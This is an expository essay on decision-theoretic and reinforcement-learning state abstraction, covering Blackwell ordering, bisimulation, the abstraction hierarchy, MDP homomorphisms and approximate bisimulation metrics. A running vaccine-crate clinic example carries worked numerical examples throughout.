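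Green and Stokey (1978) point out in *Two Representations of Information Structures and Their Comparisons* that changing the probabilities of the states doesn't change Blackwell's ordering, as long as every probability stays positive. They also consider unreliable evidence. Suppose a heat-sensitive sticker shows a crate's condition correctly 90% of the time, and a clerk who reports what the sticker shows misreads it 20% of the time. The clerk's report is correct with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. For any decision about the crate's condition, the sticker is at least as useful as the report, because anyone who sees the sticker could imitate the clerk by adding random misreadings.

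But the sticker's partition does not refine the report's, since you can't tell from the sticker what the clerk reported. Green and Stokey prove that describing the evidence differently can always restore refinement. Here, the sticker and the report together refine the report, and they contain no more information about the crate's condition than the sticker alone.

Dubra and Echenique, in *Measurability Is Not About Information*, show that Blackwell's theorem can fail for infinite sets of states if we represent information by the sigma-algebras that partitions generate. The earlier example, which divides the numbers between 0 and 1 into single points, is one such failure. Hervés-Beloso and Monteiro (2013), however, show in *Information and σ-algebras* that a larger sigma-algebra means more information when a countable list of events generates it.

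### A limited number of cells

People often have to decide which distinctions to keep. Suppose the clinic marks crates with coloured stickers, one colour for each cell. If the objective can be anything, any partition could be the best one. For a partition with k cells, take one action for each cell that scores 1 if the state is in that cell and 0 otherwise. Choosing the action that matches the cell then scores 1 in every state, and any other partition with k or fewer cells gives a lower average score.

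Even for a single objective, the best partitions of different sizes can be unrelated. Suppose each crate comes from one of three suppliers and contains one of four vaccines, with all twelve combinations equally common. Staff can return a crate to a supplier or send it to a ward. Returning it to the right supplier is worth 4, sending it to a ward that uses its vaccine is worth 5, and a mistake is worth 0.

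With three colours, staff do best by marking the supplier, which earns 4 on every crate. Marking the vaccine would earn 5 on three vaccines and nothing on the fourth, for an average of 3.75. With four colours, marking the vaccine earns 5 on every crate. Knowing the supplier gives no information about the vaccine, so the best four-colour scheme keeps nothing from the best three-colour one. If staff keep the supplier colours and use the new colour to split one supplier's crates, they can average at most about 4.08.

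An extra cell can also be worth more than the one before it. Suppose there are two suppliers and three vaccines. Returning a crate correctly is worth 8, delivering it to the correct ward is worth 21, leaving it alone is worth 0, and any mistake is worth −1,000. With one colour, staff should leave every crate alone. With two, they can mark the supplier, return each crate correctly and gain 8. With three, they can mark the vaccine, deliver each crate correctly and gain 21. The second colour adds 8 and the third adds 13, so a small gain from one extra distinction doesn't show that the next will be small.

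An extra cell always helps a little until the person can take the best action in every state. If they take a worse action in some state, giving that state its own cell lets them take the best action there without changing what they do in the others. For example, suppose a safe has 32 equally likely codes and destroys its contents if someone enters the wrong one. Even partial information about the code is useful. With two cells, "the code is 00000" and "the code is something else", a person can open the safe one time in 32 and leave it alone otherwise.

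The same partition may also be best for different objectives. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, from agent foundations research, a wide variety of agents will learn to use the same concepts. Suppose a state has two independent features, one with four equally likely values and one with five. Each action specifies a value of one feature and a target outcome. If the feature has that value, the action produces the target with probability 0.99 for the four-valued feature and 1 for the five-valued feature. Otherwise it produces nothing.

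With four cells, agents who want different targets should all track the four-valued feature, because it gets them their target 99% of the time. With five cells, they should all switch to the other feature, even though they gain only one percentage point and have to discard the whole of the old partition. In this example, the categories agents should use depend on their capacity, not on their goals. The example is artificial and doesn't show how often real environments behave this way.

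### Objectives about one part of the world

Agreement is easier if all the objectives concern the same part of the world. In 1970 Conant and Ashby published a theorem about this as *Every Good Regulator Of A System Must Be A Model Of That System*, a title that overstates the result. *General agents contain world models* (2025) explains that the theorem actually shows, under several strong assumptions, that an agent minimising the entropy (roughly, the unpredictability) of its environment must have a policy with no randomness. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a LessWrong post, adds that a device that simply copied the system's state would count as a model of it.

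The post offers the Gooder Regulator theorem as a replacement. In its setup, a person sees some evidence, keeps a summary of it, and finds out only later which decision they face. Utility can depend only on the action and a chosen system. For the clinic, suppose the evidence is an unopened crate's morning location and label colour, and the system is the crate's condition. As before, 90% of fridge crates and 40% of shelf crates are usable, whatever their label colour.

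According to the theorem, the smallest summary that is good enough for every such decision groups pieces of evidence together exactly when they give the same probabilities for the system. Here the summary has two cells, fridge and shelf. It is enough because the evidence affects an action's expected utility only through those probabilities. A summary with fewer cells would merge evidence that gives different probabilities, which would make some decision go wrong. For example, if someone offers to buy the crate for 0.6, the clinic should keep a fridge crate, worth 0.9, and sell a shelf crate, worth 0.4. For any two different sets of probabilities, some decision of this kind has a different best action for each.

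The argument depends on the variety of decisions the person might face. If the only possible offer is 0.3, the clinic should refuse it in both cases, so it doesn't need to remember the location. The post therefore requires a "sufficiently rich" set of tasks, in which any two different sets of probabilities call for different actions in at least one task. For n different sets of probabilities, n(n − 1)/2 tasks, one for each pair, are always enough. *General agents contain world models* also concludes that goal-directed agents need a predictive model to be flexible.

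When a summary must have fewer cells than this, the best grouping again depends on the objective, even though all the objectives concern condition. Suppose the cool box, which keeps 60% of crates usable, is as common as the fridge and the shelf, and the summary can have only two cells. The clinic should group the cool box with the fridge if the offer is 0.5 and with the shelf if it is 0.7. Whatever the offer, one of these two groupings is at least as good as grouping the fridge with the shelf.

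The probabilities have to be somewhere in the person's way of making decisions, but the summary can be just the word "shelf". *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* goes too far in concluding that the summary "definitely has to store exactly the posterior", meaning the probabilities given the evidence. If only 20% of shelf crates were usable, the two cells would be the same, but the clinic would make different decisions about shelf crates.

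Evidence that is useless alone can also become useful when combined with other evidence. Suppose a supplier tosses a coin for each crate and prints a code that gives the crate's true condition after heads and the opposite after tails. The code alone contains no information about the condition, so the clinic might stop recording it. But if the clinic later gets the list of coin tosses, it will need the codes to work out each crate's condition. Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024) show in *Comparisons of Signals* that for one signal to be more valuable than another whatever other signals a person can see, every reading of the better signal has to reveal either the state or the other signal's reading.

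### Merging states with similar utilities

In practice, people often start with a detailed model and look for states to merge. In *Utility-Based Abstraction and Categorization*, Eric Horvitz and Adrian Klein judge a merger by the spread of utilities it creates. For each action, they subtract its lowest utility in the merged group from its highest, then take the largest difference. Searching every partition would take too long, so their program starts with each state in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. One measure of the distance between two states is the Euclidean distance between their utility vectors, with one entry per action. The distance between two groups is the largest distance between a state in one and a state in the other. The user decides how large a spread to accept.

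Their example is a robot that collects rubbish in a computer-science department. It can recharge while scanning for rubbish, beep for help, wander noting where rubbish is, or gather it. Each action has a quietness score and an efficiency score in each of six kinds of location, and its utility there is a weighted sum of the two.

The engineers first give quietness a weight of 0.1 and efficiency a weight of 0.9. The program merges offices with classrooms, with a spread of 0.12, and then adds hallways, which raises the spread to 0.39. The engineers accept this and treat all three as one kind of place. The robot then disrupts classes and meetings, and after a complaint the engineers swap the two weights. The program now groups offices with restrooms and classrooms, groups stairwells with hallways, and leaves closets on their own.

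The change follows from the scores. Recharging is equally quiet in an office and a restroom, at 0.9, but its efficiency is 0.6 in the office and 0.1 in the restroom. The new weights therefore reduce the difference in utility between the two rooms from 0.45 to 0.05. Beeping is equally efficient in a hallway and a classroom, but its quietness is 0.8 in the hallway and 0.1 in the classroom, so the new weights increase the difference in utility from 0.07 to 0.63.

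A large spread doesn't always mean that a merger will lead to worse choices. The donation in the earlier example creates a spread of 1 between states that call for the same action. The robot's best actions, worked out from the same scores, show this too:

| Location | Best action, efficiency weighted 0.9 | Best action, quietness weighted 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallway | beep (0.80) | beep (0.80) |
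| Stairwell | beep (0.44) | beep (0.76) |
| Office | beep (0.76) | recharge (0.87) |
| Classroom | beep (0.73) | recharge (0.77) |
| Restroom | wander (0.70) | recharge (0.82) |
| Closet | recharge or gather (0.82) | recharge or gather (0.98) |

With the old weights, beeping is the best action in hallways, offices and classrooms, so merging them causes no loss despite the spread of 0.39. With the new weights, the same merger causes a loss. If the three places are equally likely, the best single action is to recharge, which scores 0.56 in a hallway, where beeping would score 0.80. The spread is an upper limit on the average loss from a merger, and the actual loss can be far smaller.

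Swapping the weights is a large change to the objective, but a small change can also alter the best partition. With the robot's scores, the location closest to a classroom switches from the office to the restroom when the weight on quietness passes about 0.54. In the example with three suppliers and four vaccines, suppose the value of a correct delivery to a ward rises from 5.3 to 5.4. With three colours, the average value of marking vaccines then rises from 3.975 to 4.05, which is higher than the average of 4 for marking suppliers.

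The immediate loss from keeping the old partition is small in such cases. If no utility changes by more than e, the value of each partition changes by at most e, so the old best partition is now at most 2e worse than the new one. Staff who keep the supplier colours lose only 0.05 per crate. But a series of small changes can add up to a large loss, and by then the distinctions that the new objective needs may be missing from the records. Staff can't work out which vaccine is inside from a sticker that shows the supplier. In Horvitz and Klein's example, the engineers had to redesign the robot's sensors.

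## Distinctions that matter because of what happens next

So far the clinic has made one choice and scored the result once. If it keeps a crate for many days, today's choice also affects which states it can reach tomorrow. Two states that are equally good today may then need separate cells because they lead to different futures.

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a series of choices like this. Its transition probabilities give the chance of each next state and depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability of each action, for every state. The value of a policy from a given state is the expected total of its rewards, with each reward multiplied by the discount factor once for every step of delay. If the policy takes action a in state s, then

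V(s) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′),

where R is the reward, γ is the discount factor and the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

Each day, staff either wait or swap the crate between the shelf and the fridge, and a swap takes effect the next morning. The spoilage rates differ from the earlier ones to keep the arithmetic short. A usable crate that starts the day on the shelf spoils that day with probability 0.5, one that starts in the fridge never spoils, and a spoiled crate stays spoiled. The reward is 1 for each day that starts with a usable crate, and γ is 0.9.

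A usable crate in the fridge should stay there, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Staff should move a usable crate off the shelf, which gives 1 today and an even chance of a usable crate in the fridge tomorrow, for a value of 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 5.5. A spoiled crate is worth 0. The table gives the value of each action today, assuming the best choices afterwards:

| State | Wait | Swap |
|---|---|---|
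| usable, fridge | 10 | 5.95 |
| usable, shelf | 3.475 | 5.5 |
| spoiled, either place | 0 | 0 |

The objective's two cells are enough to score a single day, but planning requires a finer partition because a usable crate is worth almost twice as much in the fridge as on the shelf.

### Bisimulation

A bisimulation, as noted earlier, preserves rewards and the chances of moving between cells. This means that if s and t share a cell, then for every action a and every cell D, R(s, a) = R(t, a) and

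Σ P(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | t, a), summing over the states s′ in D.

The states s and t may lead to different individual states, as long as the totals for each cell agree.

The idea has two older sources: lumpability in Markov chains and a similar property of finite automata. A Markov chain is like an MDP without actions or rewards. It is lumpable when its states can be grouped into cells so that all states in a cell have the same probability of moving to each cell. The cells then form a smaller Markov chain. Dean and Givan (1997) note both connections in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*.

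The other source, according to *Realizable Abstractions* (2025), is the study of transition systems and concurrent processes. For example, suppose two drinks machines each accept a coin and then dispense tea or coffee. On the first, the customer chooses the drink by pressing a button after inserting the coin. On the second, a hidden switch fixes the drink as the coin drops. Both machines can produce the same sequences, coin then tea or coin then coffee. They are not bisimilar, because after the coin the first machine can still dispense either drink and the second can dispense only one.

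Bisimulation preserves value. Xin Li (2026) proves this in *Poincaré Meets Bellman* for a fixed number of days, working backwards from the last. On the last day, states in the same cell have equal values because their rewards are equal. On any earlier day, if the next day's values are equal within each cell, an action's value depends only on its reward and its chance of leading to each cell. Both are the same throughout a cell, so that day's values are equal within each cell too. These conditions have to hold for every available action, including those the current policy never takes.

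### Splitting cells until they are stable

Dean and Givan find the coarsest bisimulation by grouping states with equal rewards into cells, then splitting those cells. A cell needs splitting if, under some action, its states differ in their chance of moving to a given cell. The procedure separates states with different chances and repeats until no cell needs splitting.

For the crate's eight states, the first partition has two cells, usable and spoiled. Under either action, a usable crate has no chance of moving to "spoiled" if it starts in the fridge and a chance of 0.5 if it starts on the shelf. The procedure therefore splits "usable" by location. Every cell is now stable:

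| Cell | Wait leads to | Swap leads to |
|---|---|---|
| usable, fridge | usable, fridge | usable, shelf |
| usable, shelf | usable, shelf (0.5) or spoiled (0.5) | usable, fridge (0.5) or spoiled (0.5) |
| spoiled | spoiled | spoiled |

Label colour makes no difference to any entry, so red and blue crates stay together. Location matters for usable crates but not for spoiled ones. A method that can only keep or drop whole variables would need four cells, because it would keep location for spoiled crates too. Dean and Givan show that an earlier method of this kind is equivalent to their procedure with some unnecessary splits, and that these splits never prevent the reduced model from giving an optimal policy.

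The order of the splits doesn't affect the result, which is the unique coarsest bisimulation. Dean and Givan prove that two states with different chances of moving to some cell can't share a cell in the final partition, so no split has to be undone. Each split adds at least one cell, so there are fewer splits than final cells, and the number of checks grows at most with the square of the number of final cells.

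When variables describe the states and logical formulas describe the cells, finding the coarsest partition is NP-hard, even if a short description of it exists. The difficulty comes from keeping the formulas in their simplest form.

A finer partition isn't always closer to being a bisimulation. If the clinic records label colour only for usable crates in the fridge, swapping a crate from the shelf leads to the cell "red, in the fridge" or "blue, in the fridge", depending on its label. The shelf cell is therefore unstable, although ignoring colour everywhere would be fine. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) gives a similar example with an agent walking to the far end of a wide hallway. The agent's sideways position is irrelevant, so the model could merge each row of squares into one state. But if it merges only one row, a step forward from that row can lead to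 any square in the next row, and the merged state doesn't determine which.

Each round of splitting can add distinctions that matter one day later than those from the round before. Suppose the fridge runs on a battery with up to 30 days of charge, which falls by one each day, and an uncharged fridge protects a crate no better than the shelf. The first round separates fridges with no charge from the rest, the second separates those with one day left, and so on. The thirtieth separates 29 days from 30. Those two states are worth 9.61 and 9.65, but an exact bisimulation still has to keep them separate.

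### Averaging over a cell

Suppose the clinic merges fridge and shelf into a single cell, "usable", and plans with only "usable" and "spoiled". The merged cell needs its own transition probabilities and rewards. Abel describes the usual method, which gives the states in the cell weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of their probabilities and rewards.

With equal weights, a usable crate spoils with probability 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 whether staff wait or swap, because spoilage depends on where the crate started the day. In the model, a usable crate is therefore worth 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.75) = 3.08 under every policy, so there is no reason to use the fridge. For a crate that is equally likely to start in either place, always waiting is actually worth 5.91 and always swapping is worth 2.82.

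Other weights don't help, because if the shelf has weight w, predicted spoilage is 0.5w under both actions. A clinic that has always kept its crates in the fridge might set w to 0, and its model would then predict that moving them to the shelf does no harm. Averaging over a cell is reliable when the mix of states within it is the same under every policy, but here the mix depends on the policy.

The crate's history also contains information that the merged cell lacks. Suppose a usable crate is equally likely to be in either place, staff wait a day, and it is still usable. The chance that it is on the shelf has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, and its chance of spoiling over the next day from 1/4 to 1/6. In a true MDP, this history would be irrelevant once the current state was known. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) shows that some groupings with this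 defect still guarantee nearly optimal choices, and that allowing them can make it possible to merge many more states. The usable/spoiled grouping has no such guarantee, because a policy based on those two cells can't have staff wait when the crate is in the fridge and swap when it is on the shelf.

### Five levels of abstraction

*Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) describes bisimulation as one of the strictest forms of state abstraction. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) arranges it and four weaker requirements in a hierarchy. In the table, a "cell policy" makes the same choice in every state of a cell, and "planning" means finding the best policy in a model built by weighted averaging.

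| What states in the same cell share | What planning with the cells gets right |
|---|---|
| rewards and chances of moving to each cell (bisimulation) | the value of every cell policy, and the probability of every sequence of rewards |
| the value of every action, under every cell policy | the value of every cell policy |
| the value of every action, if the best choices follow | the best policy, and the value of any first action followed by the best choices |
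| the best action and its value | the best policy and its value |
| the best action | nothing guaranteed |

A grouping that meets one requirement also meets all those below it. The first two levels therefore rank all cell policies correctly. The third ranks current actions correctly if the best choices are made afterward, but it can misrank policies that keep choosing suboptimal actions. The fourth identifies a best policy but may not rank the rest.

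Abel states the second requirement for every policy, not just cell policies, which would break the hierarchy if taken literally. For example, under a policy that waits if the label is red and swaps if it is blue, usable crates in the fridge have values of 10 and 3.19, although a bisimulation puts them in the same cell. Restricting the requirement to cell policies does not lower the best achievable value, because some cell policy is always at least as good as any policy that uses the labels.

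For the crate, the first four levels give the same three cells, because the values 10, 5.5 and 0 are all different. Separating these levels requires more states.

Suppose the clinic has no crate today, and compare two orders. One will bring one usable crate tomorrow, and the other has an even chance of bringing two or none. All the vaccine must go out that day, and each usable crate earns a reward of 1. Both orders are worth 0.9 under every policy, so the second level can merge them. Bisimulation distinguishes them because they lead to different cells. The difference matters to anyone who cares about risk. With Buchak's r(p) = p², the certain crate scores 1 and the gamble scores 2 × 0.25 = 0.5.

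Now suppose a second storeroom has a sunny shelf, where a usable crate always spoils by the end of the day. A usable crate that starts the day there is worth 1, whatever staff do. Suppose also that a missing crate has a one in nine chance of turning up tomorrow, usable and in the main fridge, and is otherwise lost for good. It is worth 0.9 × 1/9 × 10 = 1, whatever staff do today. The third level can merge these two states, but the second can't, because if staff always swap, the missing crate is worth only 0.32 while the one on the sunny shelf is still worth 1. Changing the discount factor would also make their values differ.

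The second storeroom has its own fridge, where a usable crate is worth 10, as in the main one. Waiting is the best action in both, so the fourth level can merge the two fridges. But taking a crate out is worth 5.95 in the main storeroom and 1.9 in the sunny second one, so staff who have to empty one fridge for a day need the distinction that this merger removed. Records may not show that distinction if staff have never taken crates out of a fridge. Xin Li points out that someone who only ever waits has no evidence about whether two situations also match under other actions.

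### Grouping by best action

Grouping states by their best action is enough for a one-off decision. It can cause errors in planning over many days, because the averaged value of a cell is used to calculate the value of every state that leads to that cell.

The best action for a usable crate is to wait if it is in the fridge and swap if it is on the shelf. Both actions are equally good for a spoiled crate, so spoiled crates can join either group. This gives two possible groupings, each with two cells.

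One grouping puts spoiled crates in the same cell as usable crates in the fridge. With equal weights, this mixed cell has a reward of 0.5 and a calculated value of 7.25, while "usable, shelf" has a reward of 1 and a calculated value of 7.75. Because the shelf looks better, the resulting policy is to take crates out of the fridge and leave them on the shelf, which is wrong for every usable crate. Under this policy, a usable crate has a value of 2.64 in the fridge and 1.82 on the shelf, instead of 10 and 5.5. Any weights that give spoiled crates a positive share lead to the same policy.

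In the other grouping, spoiled crates share a cell with usable crates on the shelf. With equal weights, the value of "usable, fridge" in the model is 10 and the value of the mixed cell is 8.46. The second value is much too high, but the best actions in the model are still to wait in "usable, fridge" and swap in the mixed cell, which is correct. Both groupings meet the same requirement, so the requirement alone doesn't show whether planning will work.

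This explains an apparent conflict in Abel's account. A table there lists no loss of value for grouping by best action, yet under a theorem from Li and colleagues, such groupings don't always preserve the optimal policy. The table is correct because the cells can express an optimal policy, but the theorem concerns planning with the cells, which may select a different policy. Walsh and colleagues note that searching directly among policies may still be effective. For instance, the clinic could try all four cell policies on real crates and keep the one with the best results.

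Q-learning estimates the value of each action from experience, correcting the estimate after every step. According to Walsh and colleagues, it settles on correct values and an optimal policy with the first three levels of the hierarchy. With the fourth, the estimates may never settle unless the learner keeps to a fixed policy while collecting experience, but the action with the highest estimate is still optimal. With grouping by best action, the estimates can settle on values that rank the wrong action highest.

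The same problem affects planning in their grid world. Using only the coordinate that determines the best action gives a suboptimal policy, while using both coordinates guarantees an optimal one.

### Matching actions as well as states

These groupings compare the effects of the same action in different states, so they depend on how we name the actions. If the clinic's actions are "fridge tonight" and "shelf tonight" instead of "wait" and "swap", then "fridge tonight" is a best choice in every state. Grouping by best action then needs only one cell, although planning with that cell would give the two actions equal value. To carry out the instruction, staff would still have to see where the crate is.

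An MDP homomorphism can relabel actions differently in each state. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a map from states to abstract states and, for each state, a map from its actions to abstract actions. Every abstract state and action must correspond to at least one original. If two state-action pairs map to the same abstract pair, they must have equal rewards and equal probabilities of moving to each abstract state.

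Suppose the clinic has two mirror-image storerooms, with the fridge on the left in one and on the right in the other. The actions are "put the crate on the left" and "put the crate on the right". Bisimulation needs five cells, because "left" protects the crate in one room and exposes it in the other. A homomorphism can map "left" in the first room and "right" in the second to the same abstract action, "use the fridge", which reduces the model to the original three cells.

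Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, extended Dean and Givan's method to exploit such symmetries, which are common in movement. In walking, for example, "advance the free leg" means moving the right leg when the left is planted and the left leg when the right is planted (Rosas, 2026, *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*). Merging states alone can't represent this correspondence between actions.

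### Models that need only get some values right

Another way to ask less of a model is to choose in advance which calculations it has to get right. A Bellman update calculates a state's value by adding the reward to the discounted average of the next states' estimated values. Under the value equivalence principle, which *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* credits to Grimm and colleagues in 2020, a model only has to give the same Bellman updates as the real environment for a chosen set of policies and value functions.

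A model can meet this standard and still make very bad predictions. Swapping a usable crate from the shelf is equally likely to lead to the fridge or to spoilage, so the average of tomorrow's values is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that the crate stays usable on the shelf with probability 10/11 and spoils with probability 1/11. Its average is 10/11 × 5.5 + 1/11 × 0 = 5, so the update is correct. But if the clinic later uses the model to forecast spoilage, it will get a probability of 1/11 instead of 1/2.

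Adding value functions to the chosen set rules out more errors. Suppose the set contains, for each state, a function equal to 1 there and 0 elsewhere. If the model has the right rewards and gives the right updates for these functions under every action, all its transition probabilities are correct. With a more limited set, the model is reliable only for the chosen value functions and those built from them by scaling and adding.

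### Which properties carry over

People might want to work out properties other than value in a small model and apply them to a large one. Examples are whether a policy can ever lead to spoilage, and which states behave alike. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Luo and Baltieri, 2026) proves general results about the properties that carry over.

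Their results apply to maps that preserve a system's structure. We can take one step in the detailed model and then look up the cell, or look up the cell first and take one step in the small model. The map preserves structure if both routes give the same probabilities and each state produces the same observation as its cell. With φ as the abstraction map, the condition on probabilities is

P(z′ | φ(s), a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a), summing over the detailed states s′ in cell z′.

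Zhang and colleagues express this with coalgebras. A coalgebra here is a set of states with a function that gives what each state can do in one step. The maps that preserve this structure are called coalgebra homomorphisms. When the observation is the reward, these maps are exactly the bisimulations, the groupings at the top of the hierarchy.

The properties they cover have a rule about what happens one step later. For example, a set of states is safe under a policy if every state in it is acceptable and is certain to lead to a state in the set. Under a policy of always waiting, "usable, fridge" is a safe set because the crate is usable and stays in that cell. The set of all usable states isn't safe, since a crate on the shelf may spoil.

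A proposed property of the abstract states can be extended to the detailed model by giving each detailed state the same property as its cell. One theorem shows that if the extended property obeys the one-step rule in the detailed model, then the original property obeys it in the abstract model, as long as every abstract state contains at least one detailed state. People will usually want the reverse, since the abstract model is easier to check. For safety the reverse also holds, because both checks use the same probabilities of entering each cell. The clinic can therefore check the policy on three cells and apply the result to all eight states.

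Another theorem carries a property of the detailed states over to the cells. For a yes-or-no property, a cell has the property if at least one of its members does. Suppose someone has shown only that red-labelled usable crates in the fridge form a safe set under always waiting. The theorem allows the whole "usable, fridge" cell to count as safe, because its members behave alike. The same step would wrongly label crates on the shelf as safe under the grouping into usable and spoiled, because that grouping doesn't preserve structure.

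Equal value under a policy, which Zhang and colleagues also call value equivalence, is a weaker relation between states because differences in immediate reward and in later prospects can cancel, as they do for the crate on the sunny shelf and the missing crate. Having the same prediction for the next observation is a weaker relation too. With the battery-powered fridge, a crate is certain to be usable tomorrow whether the battery has one day of charge left or 30. A model that merges these states predicts the crate's condition tomorrow perfectly, but it can't predict its condition two days ahead.

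Predicting both the reward and the next cell is enough to satisfy the structure-preserving condition. Zhang and colleagues use this to explain why models trained to predict their own next abstract state can recover a bisimulation without calculating how similar each pair of states is.

Their theorems require exact equality, and they leave approximate maps to future work. Measured probabilities will rarely be exactly equal, so a real model may have almost no states to merge. In *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, Even-Dar and Mansour give a polynomial-time test for whether two MDPs are equivalent, but prove that if small differences are allowed, finding the smallest approximately equivalent model is NP-hard.

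## Approximate and learned state abstractions

An exact bisimulation has to separate states that differ only slightly, such as 29 and 30 days of charge in the battery-powered fridge. Suppose the clinic also buys a second fridge, in which a usable crate spoils with probability 0.01 a day instead of 0. The two fridges need separate cells, even though staff should leave a crate in place whichever fridge it is in. Rosas calculated exact bisimulations for three standard test problems, each with more than a thousand state-action pairs, and none of the problems got smaller.

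### Tolerances and distances

One remedy is to allow a tolerance. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study groupings with approximate model similarity. For each action, any two states in the same cell have rewards that differ by at most η, and their probabilities of moving to any given cell also differ by at most η. With η = 0.01, the two fridges can share a cell, and the clinic's model again has three cells: usable in a fridge, usable on the shelf, and spoiled.

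With a tolerance, there may be no single coarsest grouping. Suppose a third fridge has a daily spoilage rate of 0.02. The 0.01 fridge can share a cell with either of the others, but all three can't share one because the best and worst differ by 0.02, more than the tolerance allows. The clinic has to choose between the two groupings, and neither is a coarsening of the other.

A bisimulation metric postpones that choice by giving every pair of states a distance. For states s and t,

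d(s, t) = max over actions a of [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ × W(s, t, a) ],

where W is the distance between the two distributions of next states. To calculate W, imagine turning one distribution into the other by moving probability between states. Moving an amount p from state x to state y costs p × d(x, y), and W is the lowest possible total cost. Since d appears on both sides, the usual method is to start with every distance at 0 and apply the formula until the numbers settle. Rosas credits this construction to Ferns and colleagues and notes that the states at distance 0 from each other are the ones a bisimulation can merge.

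For the crate with its original fridge and γ = 0.9, "usable, fridge" is 10 from "spoiled", and "usable, shelf" is 5.5 from it. Both distances equal the difference in optimal value. The two usable states are 8.18 apart, although their optimal values, 10 and 5.5, differ by only 4.5. If staff wait, the crate in the fridge stays there, while the one on the shelf is equally likely to stay usable or spoil. The distance d between the two usable states therefore satisfies d = 0.9 × (0.5 × d + 0.5 × 10).

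The distance is this large because the formula compares the same action in both states and takes the worst case. If the policy is always to wait, the crate is worth 10 in the fridge and 1.82 on the shelf, a difference of 8.18. Rosas recommends comparing each action with the closest action in the other state. Waiting in the fridge is then compared with swapping from the shelf, because a crate that survives the day ends up in the fridge either way. The distance falls to 4.5, which equals the difference in value under the best choices.

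The metric also shows how small daily differences add up. The fridges with spoilage rates of 0 and 0.01 are 0.83 apart, almost a whole day's reward.

### How much a tolerance can cost

Suppose a grouping has n cells and tolerance η, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Someone finds the best policy in the small model and uses it in the real environment. Compared with the best possible policy, they lose at most

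(2η + 2γ(n − 1)η) / (1 − γ)²

from any starting state. Starre and colleagues take this bound from work by Taïga and colleagues in 2018.

The denominator is squared because an error in one day's transition probabilities can affect the value of the entire future, which is at most 1/(1 − γ), and a similar error can occur on every later day. The factor of 2 appears because the model's value estimate may be too high for the policy selected and too low for the best one.

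For the two fridges, η = 0.01 and n = 3. With γ = 0.9, the bound is (0.02 + 0.036) / 0.01 = 5.6, and the highest possible value is 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.0596 / 0.0001 = 596, which is uninformative because the highest possible value is 100. Merging the two fridges loses nothing, because waiting is the best action in both.

A useful guarantee, such as a loss of at most 0.1 when γ = 0.9, would need a tolerance η of about 0.00018. The clinic would need to observe about eight million crate-days to estimate a spoilage rate near one half with a standard error that small.

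We can tighten the bound by giving less weight to states that rarely occur. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, weight each state's error by how often a policy visits it, with later visits discounted. They add up the weighted errors for the best policy in the real environment and the best policy in the small model. Suppose the clinic's small model uses the first fridge's spoilage rate for both fridges. If crates spend 1% of the discounted time in the second fridge under both policies, the bound is 0.018 instead of 5.6. If they spend all of it there, the bound is 1.8. But nobody knows the best policy in advance, so we have to guess the weights.

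Rosas separates two sources of error in the estimated values: unfinished calculation within the coarse model, and the merging of states that differ. More calculation helps while the first error is larger. Once the first error has shrunk to the size of the second, a finer model is needed, so his method starts with a coarse model and refines it at that point.

To build models of different sizes, he uses rate-distortion theory, the study of how much error a description must contain when it has a limited number of bits. Each model balances the information it keeps about states and actions against the average bisimulation distance between the original pairs and their replacements. A state can be assigned to several abstract states with different probabilities. The table shows how much of each test problem remained, as a share of the original number of state-action pairs:

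| Problem | Exact bisimulation | Exact MDP homomorphism | Rosas's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms (walking between rooms) | 100% | 95% | 32% |
| Taxi (collecting and delivering passengers) | 100% | 33% | 16% |
| DoorKey (fetching a key to open a door) | 100% | 20% | 13% |

The last column is for the first model that led to an optimal policy. The exact methods meet a stricter standard, since they also preserve the values of suboptimal actions. Rosas found that most of the saving came from merging states in Four Rooms and merging actions in Taxi. All three problems are small enough for a computer to list every state, and larger ones would need estimated distances.

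### Data gathered through an abstraction

So far we have assumed that someone knows the detailed model and simplifies it. Often, though, a learner sees only the cells and has to estimate the transition probabilities from experience. Starre and colleagues show that the usual statistical methods don't apply in this case, even when the states in each cell are similar.

Their example has four states and one action. States 1 and 2 share cell A, state 3 is cell B, and state 4 is cell C. State 1 leads to B with probability 0.6 and to C with probability 0.4, while state 2 leads to B with probability 0.4 and to C with probability 0.6. B always leads back to state 1, and C to state 2.

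Suppose the learner starts in state 1 and records where it goes each time it leaves A. The first move is to B with probability 0.6, and the second is to B with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If the two moves were independent, both would be to B with probability 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312. The true probability is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, because after a first move to B the learner always returns to state 1, where it again moves to B with probability 0.6.

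A learner that could see the states would not have this problem, because repeated transitions out of state 1 are independent in an MDP. Proofs that learning algorithms need only a limited amount of data generally rely on this independence, so they no longer hold when the learner sees only cells.

Starre and colleagues repair the proofs with a weaker property. Before each move, the history and the hidden state determine the probability of each outcome. If an outcome is scored 1 when it occurs and 0 when it doesn't, the expected difference between its score and its probability is zero, whatever happened earlier. These differences form a martingale difference sequence, so their average is very likely to be close to zero after many moves.

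The weaker property requires more data. With three cells, estimating the probabilities for one cell and action to within a total error of 0.1 at 95% confidence requires about 960 observations under the standard formula for independent samples, and about 4,060 under the martingale formula. But the data needed to learn a good policy depends on the number of cells, which may be far smaller than the number of states.

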